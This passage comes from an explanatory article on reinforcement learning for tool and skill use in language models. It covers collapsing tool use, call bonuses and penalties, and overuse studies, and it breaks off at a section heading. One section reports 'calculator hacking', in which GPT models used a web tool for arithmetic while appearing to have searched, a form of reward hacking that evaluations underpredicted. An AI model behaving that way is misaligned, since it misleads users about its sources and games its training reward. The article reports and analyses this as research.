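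Su and colleagues say the model used its tools less because it failed more often with them than when it reasoned in text, and because it could answer many of the training questions without them. Each drop in use left the model with less practice, so it had less chance to improve. Even if it had later become good enough for the tools to help, training would have pushed it back towards them only weakly, because *p* was already low.

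The benchmark scores show why training didn't correct the problem. These are averages over the study's four tests of image and video understanding:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | 70.9 |
| Example traces only | 70.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without example traces first | 75.2 |
| Example traces, then reinforcement learning with no bonus | 75.0 |
| Example traces, then reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus | 77.5 |

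The model that abandoned its tools still gained five points over its starting point. Judged by the outcome reward, avoiding the tools was a good short-term policy. You can see that the model fell 2.5 points short only by comparing it with the last row.

The bonus in that row pays a rollout for using a tool, but only while tool use on that question is below a target. If *u* is the share of the question's rollouts that use a tool and *H* is the target, each rollout with a tool gets an extra

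*α* × max(*H* − *u*, 0)

where *α* sets the size of the bonus. With a target of 50%, one tool-using rollout in eight would earn 0.375*α*, and the bonus would disappear once four of the eight used a tool. A separate penalty discourages using too many tools in one answer.

With the bonus, tool use fell for the first 50 steps, stayed roughly level for another 150, and then rose to about 80%. The bonus kept the model practising with the tools until they began to help, but it was not enough by itself. A model that had not learned from example traces went from using tools in about 20% of its rollouts to not using them at all. Another model, trained on examples that never showed a mistake being corrected, sometimes ran a tool for the bonus and ignored the result.

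Tool use doesn't always collapse. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained a newer family of Qwen models with a Python interpreter, web search and an image-zoom tool. About 25% of their 64,000 fine-tuning traces contained a tool call. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model used a tool in about 27% of its rollouts, close to what pure imitation would produce. Under GRPO, the rate stayed between 20% and 35%. The outcome reward neither eliminated tool use nor increased it much, so the mix of fine-tuning examples largely determined how often the model called tools.

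Kang and colleagues also looked at questions on which at least one rollout used a tool. On about 40% of them, every rollout with a tool failed. The equivalent figure for rollouts without a tool was about 25%. The gap is partly due to sample size, because on average only about two of the eight rollouts used a tool, and two attempts are more likely to all fail than six, even if the tool does no harm. Whatever the reason, when every rollout with a tool fails, GRPO has no successful call to reinforce on that question.

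A bonus for tool calls didn't help in Kang and colleagues' experiment. On four of the study's benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9 after ordinary GRPO, 50.8 with the bonus and 46.0 with a penalty for tool calls. The bonus used by Su and colleagues, which switched off above a target, preserved a tool-calling habit that was disappearing. In Kang and colleagues' experiment the habit was stable, and the model had more to gain from using its tools better than from using them more often.

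### Starting from demonstrations

Fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning raises *p*, and often the success rate of the calls too. SkillRL included such a stage for this reason. Zhu and colleagues show more clearly how much the starting point matters, because they ran plain GRPO with and without this fine-tuning, using the same 4-billion-parameter model and no skills. They tested it on ALFWorld, the game of household chores described earlier, and on AppWorld, where the model writes code to operate nine simulated applications.

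| Training | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| Demonstrations | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| GRPO | 58.6% | 15.5% |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 93.6% | 30.4% |

In ALFWorld, demonstrations added 14 points on their own but 35 points after GRPO. The modest improvement at the start gave reinforcement learning many more successes to build on. GRPO didn't help in AppWorld, where the model solved two fewer of the 168 tasks after demonstrations and GRPO than after demonstrations alone. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, its success rate fell from 17.5% to 13.2%. These scores measure success on whole tasks, so they don't measure how much any particular call contributed to the change.

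Other work on tools also finds that results depend strongly on the starting model. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that small or weakly initialised models often fail to benefit from reinforcement learning, and recommends adding supervised signals during this training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes GRPO runs that started from base models and used only outcome rewards, in which reward eventually dropped abruptly. But it attributes the collapse to a flaw in how GRPO changes probabilities, and argues that outcome rewards are enough once developers fix that flaw. Rare calls therefore do not always explain poor results without demonstrations.

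Demonstrations can also teach a model to explore. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) describes ToolMaster, which trains models on traces where a teacher makes trial calls to unfamiliar tools before doing the task. The paper reports that this helps models handle tools they don't know. Trial calls take time and can be dangerous if a tool changes data, but these problems are smaller for skills, because opening a `SKILL.md` file normally just adds text to the prompt. Learning to check unfamiliar skills briefly could raise *p* for skills that didn't exist during training.

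### When every attempt fails

The model learns nothing from groups in which every rollout fails, and such groups will be common when a task requires a skill that the model rarely opens. DAPO, a 2025 reinforcement-learning method that *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* cites as a response to this problem, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more tasks to fill the batch, so each update contains only groups the model can learn from. But discarding a failed group doesn't produce the missing call, and it removes the tasks on which the skill would have been most valuable.

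*GDEPO* (2026) raises this objection to discarding groups. It instead samples the same task again until an attempt succeeds or it reaches a set limit. Suppose a task is solvable only with a skill, the model opens that skill in 1% of attempts, and half of those attempts succeed. On average, one attempt in 200 will succeed. Even 64 attempts would include a success only 27% of the time, so resampling takes a lot of compute when calls are very rare.

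Developers can also make the new attempts more informative than the old ones. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, a simulator writes diagnostic feedback about a failed tool call, and the model makes several new attempts with that feedback in its prompt. Alternatively, developers can replace one of the failures with a demonstration. One success among eight rollouts would have an advantage of +2.65, which is a strong signal. However, the demonstration comes from another source, and the model may have given it a tiny probability, so the update needs a correction for the mismatch. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes RL-PLUS, a method that makes such a correction.

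Kang and colleagues concentrate the extra attempts on the call itself. When every rollout with a tool fails on a question, their method, AXPO, keeps the model's text up to the marker that opens the call, then samples several new versions of the call and everything after it. Every new attempt contains a tool call. If *q* is the usual rate of tool use and *r* is the success rate of rollouts that use a tool, the chance of getting at least one successful call from *N* fresh rollouts is

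1 − (1 − *qr*)^*N*

When every attempt starts from an opened call, *q* becomes 1. With a tool-use rate of 27% and a hypothetical success rate of 20% per call, four fresh rollouts would include at least one successful call 20% of the time, while four attempts from the opened call would do so 59% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the method reuses reasoning that has already led to one failure.

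AXPO recovered a success in about 12% of the groups where all the tool-using rollouts had failed. The rate of tool use rose by 28 points over training with AXPO but stayed flat with GRPO. Final scores improved less. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3 across nine benchmarks, compared with 60.5 with GRPO, and the two smaller models gained 1.1 and 1.4 points.

Comparing AXPO with GRPO given more rollouts suggests that it matters where the extra attempts start. Doubling the number of GRPO rollouts raised the four-benchmark average from 51.9 to 52.4, while AXPO reached 53.9 with at most 25% more rollouts. A version of AXPO that restarted from scratch instead of from the opened call reached 52.1. But AXPO needs at least one rollout that has started a call, so it suits a model that uses tools in a quarter of its attempts but can't help with a skill that the model never starts to use.

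### Inserting skills at random

A harness can guarantee that a model practises with a skill by putting the skill's text into the prompt. TrackRL, a method from Zhu and colleagues, does this at random within each group of eight rollouts, which also lets the researchers measure whether the skill helps. It finds up to three relevant task-level skills and three step-level ones, then inserts each skill into each rollout independently with probability one half. In every group, one rollout gets no task-level skills and one gets no step-level skills.

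For each skill, the software compares the success rates of the rollouts that received it and those that didn't:

effect = successes with the skill / rollouts with it − successes without it / rollouts without it

Suppose four rollouts in a group receive a skill and three of them succeed, while only one of the four without it succeeds. The skill's estimated effect is 3/4 − 1/4, or 50 percentage points. One group is far too small for a reliable estimate, so TrackRL averages over many groups, giving more weight to those with more rollouts and a more even split between rollouts with and without the skill. It gradually discounts old results because a skill's value changes as the model learns.

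The running scores in Skill1 can make a useless skill look good because the software supplies it on easy tasks. *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score, the success rate of all episodes that received a skill, so every skill in a successful episode shares the credit. TrackRL assigns skills at random and compares rollouts on the same task, so the task's difficulty can't make one skill look better than another. Because the assignments are independent, a skill also doesn't consistently get credit for the effect of another skill supplied alongside it.

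In ALFWorld, without demonstrations first, the model scored 78.1% with skills in its prompt and 72.7% without them, compared with 58.6% for plain GRPO. When the researchers inserted or withheld all the skills as a group, the score with skills was only 61.7%. Each evaluation used 128 games, so sampling error is about four points and is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though variation between training runs could also contribute.

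Like SkillRL, TrackRL inserts the skills itself, so it doesn't train the decision to open them. But a developer who wants to train that decision could use the measured effects to identify the skills worth opening, then write demonstrations for those skills instead of encouraging the model to open everything.

### Does reinforcement learning add behaviour or amplify it?

All these remedies assume that reinforcement learning works best on behaviour that the model already samples. Researchers disagree about whether it can also produce new behaviour. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods mostly amplify abilities the model already has. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, measuring pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of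 *k* attempts at a problem succeeds.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about nine points at *k* = 128. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes good solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems that the model can ever solve.

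Because lucky guesses could inflate scores when a model gets hundreds of attempts, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution for most of those problems. The programming tests, where guessing rarely works, showed the same pattern. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a stronger model beat its original version at every *k* they plotted. This suggests that demonstrations can add behaviour that reinforcement learning alone would not have found.

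These models solved their problems without interacting with an environment, and Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction might allow reinforcement learning to do more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a search tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once by fine-tuning on expert traces for the same questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. The table counts questions solved at least once:

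| Questions (100 of each) | Original | Fine-tuned | GRPO | Gained / lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On the last kind of question, GRPO's lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a tool-using agent can do.

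The counts are small for such a strong conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Combining the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is some evidence of a real improvement. But the original model may still be able to solve a question that it failed 64 times. If it had a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it would fail all 64 attempts about 53% of the time.

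Their analysis also suggests something close to amplification. They find that GRPO gave more weight to strategies the original model already had, and that most of the improvement came from how the agent used the retrieved information, not from what it searched for. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that reinforcement learning created a new habit of making calls.

Zhai and colleagues' result complicates the case for demonstrations. Fine-tuning lowered the number of solvable questions of the last kind from 77 to 73, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiment, learning from a stronger model had widened the range of questions the model could solve. The demonstrations were very different. Zhai and colleagues built 200 traces from the annotated answers to their questions, while Yue and colleagues examined a model trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. A small set of uniform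 examples may teach a model one way of working and weaken others.

Later work hasn't settled whether reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can, using a curriculum, a planned progression of training tasks. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached".

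Results from a small web-browsing agent fit amplification well. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), GRPO gave no clear improvement on tasks the agent had already mastered. The researchers then chose ten tasks on which random sampling succeeded more often than always picking the most likely token. On one of them, drawing a line, the most likely output never worked, but sampled outputs worked more than half the time. The same training raised success on the ten tasks by 22 points, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 40.

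Amplification would be enough to fix many missed calls. A behaviour with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once in 92% of sets of 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues' measure would count it as something the model could already do. Raising a skill's invocation rate from 1% to 90% would therefore not count as a new ability, even though users would see the model open the skill far more often.

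If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies existing behavior, its effect on a new skill depends on how often the model already opens unfamiliar skills. The skill's name doesn't have to appear in the training data, because the model can copy it from the list in its prompt. Models that call skills as often as those in SkillsBench already make plenty of calls that training can reinforce. A model that loads a skill in 1 of 120 audits would probably need demonstrations first, or an instruction in the training prompt that makes the call more common. Training for a long time on tasks that need no skills is also risky, because the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed could reduce a rare call to almost nothing before a useful skill is available.

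If reinforcement learning can also add new behaviour, it might teach a model to combine skills in ways that no demonstration showed, such as using one skill's instructions to decide which skill to open next. The model would still have to sample the first call before training could reward anything that followed.

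## What happens when training rewards the call itself?

The Hacker News commenter claimed that forcing a model to always use skills would make it "dumber". One way to force this is to give a bonus for every call during training. The bonus in Su and colleagues' experiment helped, but it switched off once enough attempts used a tool. A permanent bonus continues after the model has learned to use the tool well, so it can also reward calls that don't help with the task.

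### How a bonus or a cost changes the decision

Suppose an attempt earns 1 for solving the task and 0 for failing, plus a bonus *b* if it contains a call. Let *s*₁ and *s*₀ again be the chances of success with and without the call. The expected reward is *s*₁ + *b* with the call and *s*₀ without it, so a model that maximises reward calls whenever

*s*₁ − *s*₀ > −*b*

The model therefore makes calls that lower its chance of success by up to *b*. If training instead subtracts a penalty *c* for the call, the model calls only when *s*₁ − *s*₀ > *c*, so it skips calls that would help by less than *c*.

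Take three invented tasks on which a call changes the chance of success by +0.30, +0.02 and −0.05. The last column gives the average change in success compared with never calling:

| Training reward | Tasks on which the model calls | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Success, plus a bonus of 0.10 | +0.30, +0.02 and −0.05 | +9.0 points |
| Success only | +0.30 and +0.02 | +10.7 points |
| Success, minus a cost of 0.05 | +0.30 | +10.0 points |
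| Success, minus a cost of 0.35 | None | 0 |

The bonus does some damage, but much less than too high a penalty on calls. But the result depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If a call raises the success rate by 30 points on one task in ten and lowers it by 5 points on the other nine, the same bonus makes the model call on all ten, and its average success rate falls 1.5 points below what it would be if the model never called. Most skills are irrelevant to most tasks, so a general bonus for opening skills risks this kind of loss.

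An uncapped bonus for each call also rewards repetition. At 0.10 per call, ten pointless calls bring as much reward as solving the task.

These thresholds assume that training maximises the average reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can greatly increase the effect of a small bonus on some tasks. Suppose all eight rollouts solve a task, four of them with a call, and the bonus is 0.05. The rewards are then 1.05 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.025, and the advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. If half of the rollouts succeed, and calls are equally common among successes and failures, the bonus raises a rollout's advantage by only about 0.1. The push towards calling is about 20 times stronger on the task that the model already solves every time, where the call is least likely to be useful.

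### How calls multiply without a bonus

Training can produce too many calls even if the reward doesn't depend on them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They fine-tuned the models on examples, then used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on the AIME, a difficult American school competition.

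The decision rule explains part of this, because without a bonus or penalty for calling, any gain in accuracy justifies a call, even a hundredth of a percentage point. The policy gradient also reinforces needless calls in successful attempts. The rule doesn't explain calls that lower accuracy, because a model that maximised this reward perfectly would avoid them.

To judge whether the extra calls were excessive, Zeng and colleagues estimated an upper bound on useful calls. They sampled 1,024 attempts per problem from each model before reinforcement learning, found the most calls it needed to reach a correct answer, and averaged this number over the problems. After reinforcement learning, the models consistently made more calls than this estimate.

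That bound comes from weaker models, though. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 10.4% for the original Qwen model. Some of the newly solved problems may have needed more calls. A later experiment in the same study gives better evidence of waste, because a small penalty removed most of the calls with little loss of accuracy.

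An outcome reward doesn't always increase tool use. In Su and colleagues' experiment it reduced tool use to zero, and in Kang and colleagues' it left the rate roughly unchanged. These differences would be expected if the reward depends on how much a model currently benefits from its tools. Su and colleagues' model failed more often with its tools than without them, whereas Python is useful for competition mathematics from the start.

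Zeng and colleagues also tested 16 existing models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They classed a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it without a tool in at least four of eight attempts. The models averaged about 0.9 tool calls on each simple problem and only slightly more on the others. Giving Gemini 3 the tool lowered its accuracy on simple problems from 98.0% to 86.5%.

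This way of sorting problems exaggerates the harm. Problems that a model got right partly by luck without the tool were more likely to count as simple, which inflated the no-tool score on simple problems. Combining the simple and complex problems removes this bias. Gemini 3's overall accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.0%, a drop of about 2 points instead of 11. GPT-5.2 fell from 95.3% to 91.5%, but it made only about one call per ten problems. Those calls could explain the whole drop only if more than a third of them had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Having the tool in the prompt may have affected the answers in other ways.

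The same model can make needless calls on some problems and miss needed ones on others. Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 tool-free answers to each problem to estimate how well a model could do alone. On problems Qwen3-8B solved in more than 90% of these attempts, it still averaged 2.2 calls when given the tool. On problems it solved in less than 20%, both it and Gemini 3 often made no calls. A penalty on all calls would reduce needless calls on the easy problems but could make the model even less likely to call on the hard ones.

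### Using a browser as a calculator

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

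A bonus for using the web tool could produce this behaviour. If the reward program counts browser calls without checking what they do, the model earns as much for doing a sum as for running a search, and the sum is much easier to get right. But Williams and colleagues don't identify the reward responsible. OpenAI's label for the behaviour in its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", suggests another possible incentive. A model that has to cite the pages it finds can avoid that work by making a call that returns no pages.

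The behaviour continued in later models. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade samples of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They found calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4 (about one in 2,800). The arithmetic may often have been correct, but the behaviour damages users' trust because they may believe that the model checked a source when it didn't.

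The same work suggests that such habits are hard to measure before release. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers had it write new replies to conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2. This method predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, which was about 21 times too low and the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real product. A developer who trains with a bonus for calls therefore can't assume that an ordinary test will reveal what kind of calls the model has learned to make.

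### Training a model to hold back

Zeng and colleagues tried to reverse the growth in calls by penalizing them. They took models already trained with the outcome reward and continued reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and 1 − 0.05*k* for a correct one, where *k* is the number of calls, up to 16. They also sampled 32 rollouts per problem, so that each group was more likely to contain a correct answer with few calls.

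The table shows accuracy, with the average number of calls per problem in brackets:

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7 billion parameters, with the cost | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32 billion parameters, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
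| 32 billion parameters, with the cost | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Calls fell by about two-thirds for the smaller model and three-fifths for the larger one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.6 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's loss came from AIME 2024, where its accuracy dropped 4.2 points. That is ten of 240 attempts, so chance could explain the drop.

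The cost applies only to correct answers, and this makes it gentler on hard problems. With one call, the expected reward is 0.95*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁), compared with *s*₀ − (1 − *s*₀) without it. The call is worthwhile when

*s*₁ − *s*₀ > 0.025 × *s*₁

The call has to add at least 2.25 points if the model succeeds 90% of the time with it, but only half a point if the model succeeds 20% of the time with it.

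Penalizing tool calls in failed attempts as well would be risky when the model hasn't yet learned to use a tool. If every rollout in a group failed, those without a call would get the highest reward, and GRPO would teach the model to stop calling the tool on the tasks it can't do alone. Penalizing calls too early could therefore cause the learning trap that Su and colleagues found.

In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers instead of a reward. Each pair answered the same GSM8K problem, one correctly with few calls and the other with many. Direct preference optimization then made the answer with few calls more likely relative to the other. This cut calls by 23% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python. Average accuracy rose by 1 and 3 points, respectively. But Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 33.3%, while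 its score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so it is unclear whether training on easy school problems led the model to make too few calls on hard ones.

Earlier methods had tried to teach models to avoid unnecessary tool calls. SMART, a 2025 method by Cheng Qian and others, fine-tunes a model on worked examples that explain, step by step, whether the model can rely on its own knowledge or needs a tool. Unlike a numerical reward, these examples include the reason for each decision. SMART's developers reported 24% fewer tool calls and a performance gain of more than 37%.

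OTC (Optimal Tool Calls), a 2025 reinforcement-learning method by Hongru Wang and others, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the model makes more calls than necessary. A wrong answer gets no reward however few calls the model made, so giving up quickly doesn't help. If the factor for one call is 0.9, the call is worthwhile when 0.9 times the success rate with the tool exceeds the success rate without it. A model that succeeds 80% of the time alone would need to reach about 89% with the tool, while one that succeeds 10% of the time would need only about 11%. Wang and others reported cutting calls by up to about 70% with similar accuracy.

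### Counting missed calls too

A model can reach similar accuracy with fewer calls even if it has stopped making some useful ones. Suppose a penalty on calls eliminates six that each lowered the chance of success by 5 points and one that raised it by 30. The average stays the same, but the user whose task needed that last call is worse off. Zeng and colleagues' results for their penalty, like the headline results for SMART and OTC, combine accuracy with the number of calls, so a missed call shows up only if it lowers the average.

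When2Call, a 2025 benchmark by Hayley Ross, Ameya Mahabaleshwarkar and Yoshi Suhara, tests whether a model correctly chooses between calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying that the available tools can't help, and answering directly. Some questions require a call, so a model that never calls a tool scores badly. Ross and colleagues found that training on preferred and rejected responses worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a call would raise the model's success on a longer task.

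Wu and colleagues later measured the value of a call more directly, using paired runs, and found both needless and missed calls. Their small program for predicting when a call is needed could correct both kinds of error. On the task of describing people and places, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's search rate from 30% to 72% and its score from 0.72 to 0.76. On word problems with very large numbers, it cut Gemma 3 27B's calculator use from 94% to 29% and raised its score from 0.56 to 0.59. A fixed bonus can't make both corrections because it pushes every decision in the same direction.

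The program also helped when Wu and colleagues limited how many tasks could use a tool. With searches allowed on 40% of the descriptions, Gemma scored 0.71 when the program chose the tasks and 0.67 when the model chose. Part of this advantage comes from the fact that the program could rank all the tasks before any searches were used, while the model's searches went to the first tasks on which it called the tool, in the order they appeared.

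Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, built the cost into the harness and left the model unchanged. Their program takes a list of tools ranked by relevance and decides how many to offer the model before it starts work. The payoff for a set of tools is

1 if the set contains every tool the task requires, otherwise 0, minus *λ* × (total cost of the set)

where *λ* determines how much the cost counts. Leaving out a single required tool loses the whole point, so the program learns to avoid missing tools as well as unnecessary ones. It also has to look beyond the next tool. If a task needs two tools, adding just one gains nothing, and a program that looked only one step ahead would stop too soon. Feng and colleagues therefore compare stopping now with the best longer list.

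Their analysis also shows why relevance alone is a poor guide when tools differ in cost. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to the chance of success at a cost of 5, and another adds 0.3 at a cost of 1. If *λ* is 0.2, the weighted costs are 1.0 and 0.2, so only the second tool is worth calling. A ranking by relevance would still put the first tool ahead.

In a test of customer service for a simulated shop, the program reduced the number of information-gathering tools offered to the model from 7 to an average of 4.4, while task success remained comparable. Removing tools prevents needless calls to them, but it can't prevent a model from ignoring a useful tool that is still on the list.

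### When forcing a call helps

Forcing a model to use a skill or tool does not always make it "dumber". Forced loading helped Claude Opus 4.6 in Liu and colleagues' test, where the skills matched the task. In Wu and colleagues' test on people and places, all seven models scored at least as well when they searched every time as when they decided for themselves, and better than when they never searched.

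Many of those forced searches were still unnecessary, and they took time and, with a paid search service, cost money. GPT-5.5 gained so little on average that 500 searches may not have been worth it.

Accuracy falls when the model can't use a tool properly, as with Llama 3.2 and the calculator, or when the call distracts it from a method that already works. But discouraging every call can also lower accuracy, as Sun and colleagues' ban on tools did in When2Tool.

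Liu and colleagues also force-loaded only a few skills chosen for the task. Loading all 83 skills in the smart-contract study would fill the prompt with mostly irrelevant instructions, so it might not produce the same gain.

An instruction to load particular skills also affects only the sessions that contain it. A training bonus changes the model's weights, so the habit of calling skills can carry over to tasks where no available skill is useful. A developer who wants to reward calls could limit the bonus to tasks where a comparison like Zhu and colleagues' has shown that the skill raises success. The developer could also include similar tasks without a useful skill and give no bonus for calls on them.

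## Why is "use this when relevant" hard to enforce?

The third claim in the Hacker News comment was that training can't enforce the use of skills, because skills rely on ambiguous human language. Software can guarantee that the model makes some call and that the call has the right format. But it can guarantee a call exactly when the trigger condition holds only if a program can check that condition, and "when relevant" doesn't specify anything a program can check.

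### What software can guarantee

Constrained decoding guarantees the format. Before the model picks each token, software compares the text so far with a formal description of a valid call and works out which tokens could come next. It then masks all the others, which means setting their scores to minus infinity so that the softmax gives them a probability of zero. If *A* is the set of tokens that remain, each of them gets the new probability

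*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (sum of *p* over *A*)

In Google's Tokyo example, the only function is `get_current_weather`. Once the model has written `call:`, the mask removes every token that doesn't continue that name, then every token that isn't an opening bracket, and so on to the end of the call. The call can still contain the wrong city, since that is also a valid argument. The mask also doesn't prevent missed calls, because a format that allows ordinary answers has to let the model start a sentence instead of a call.

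Forced tool choice removes the option of answering in prose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs let a developer require a call to some tool, or to one particular tool. Software can enforce this by masking every token that would begin a prose answer. Suppose a model would answer in prose 88% of the time, call a weather tool 9% and call a calendar tool 3%. With prose masked, it would call the weather tool 75% of the time and the calendar tool 25%.

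Forcing a tool call works well when the developer already knows that a request needs one. If the developer forces a call on every request, a model with a weather tool will fetch the weather even when the user asks for a joke. Adding a "no tool needed" option to the list of tools fixes that, but then the model can pick this option when it does need a tool.

To get a model to call a skill only when it is relevant, someone or something has to judge relevance, and a trace doesn't contain that judgement. If the model loads no skill, for example, the trace doesn't show whether it should have.

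### Labels from a rule or a judge

A keyword rule is the easiest way to add the missing label. A developer might treat a PDF skill as relevant whenever the request contains "PDF", "form" or "scan". Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks need the skill, and the rule fires on 70 of those and on 45 of the other 900. The rule then has a recall of 70% (the share of relevant tasks it catches) and a precision of 70/115, or 61% (the share of its firings that are correct).

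If the developer rewards a model for calling the skill exactly when the rule's condition is met, a model that always follows the rule will miss 30 useful calls and make 45 needless ones. A model with perfect judgement would lose reward on those 75 tasks, so training would teach it to repeat the rule's errors.

Another language model could read each trace and judge whether the skill was relevant. Suppose this judge is right 95% of the time, on relevant and irrelevant tasks alike, and only 5% of tasks are relevant. Out of 2,000 tasks, the numbers are:

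| | Tasks | Judge says the model should call |
|---|---|---|
| Skill relevant | 100 | 95 |
| Skill irrelevant | 1,900 | 95 |

Half of the "should have called" labels are wrong, because irrelevant tasks outnumber relevant ones by 19 to 1. The share of wrong labels grows as the model improves. If the model already calls the skill on 80 of the 100 relevant tasks and never calls it needlessly, the judge will flag 19 of the 20 missed calls but will also flag 95 sessions that don't contain one, so only 17% of its flags will be correct.

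Random errors do less damage than these figures suggest. Suppose the developer rewards the model for agreeing with the judge on all 2,000 tasks. Calling earns the reward 95% of the time on relevant tasks and 5% of the time on irrelevant ones, so the model still does best by calling exactly when the skill is relevant. The keyword rule is more harmful because its errors depend on the wording of the request, and a model can learn that pattern. Keeping only the flagged tasks and writing a call into each one is also a serious problem, because half of those examples would demonstrate a needless call and none would demonstrate leaving the skill unused.

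Requiring two judges to agree would raise the share of correct labels from 50% to 95%, but only if their errors were independent. Models that read the same vague sentence may all make the same assumption. *FCP* (2026), a study of turning requirements into formal checks, describes a requirement to reject any load that would take a gift card over $500. The requirement didn't specify whether a $5 bonus on large loads counted. In the reference reading the bonus didn't count, so the program had to accept a load of $495.01. Both independent translations counted it, as did the code from all three models under test, so the system certified code that broke the intended rule. Agreement between judges can show what most readers assume, but the writer may have meant something else.

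### How far models agree about written rules

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on a much longer text, OpenAI's public model spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The researchers, who include staff of Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, generated requests that bring two values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50% saving from cloud computing, with no caveats.

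Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each read the whole spec with a request and its answer, and judged whether the answer complied.

Over 5,000 answers, Claude found a problem with 48.1%, Gemini with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, or about 72% on average. Judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement rises above chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

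(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

This matches the value that Zhang and colleagues report, and they describe it as moderate.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained no false statements, while Claude rated it a violation of the spec's factual accuracy requirement because it left out two well-established theories. Both judges had read the same text and gave reasonable arguments. The researchers checked such cases and attribute most of the disagreement to interpretation rather than oversight.

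Judges would probably agree more often about when a typical skill applies, because Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult. Whether a task involves filling in a PDF form is easier to judge than whether an answer is objective. But a skill's description is far shorter than the spec and may include no examples to settle borderline cases. Skill authors also can't easily check for ambiguity in advance. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which proposes its own measure, researchers had no general and principled way to quantify ambiguity in written rules.

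### Turning written rules into programs

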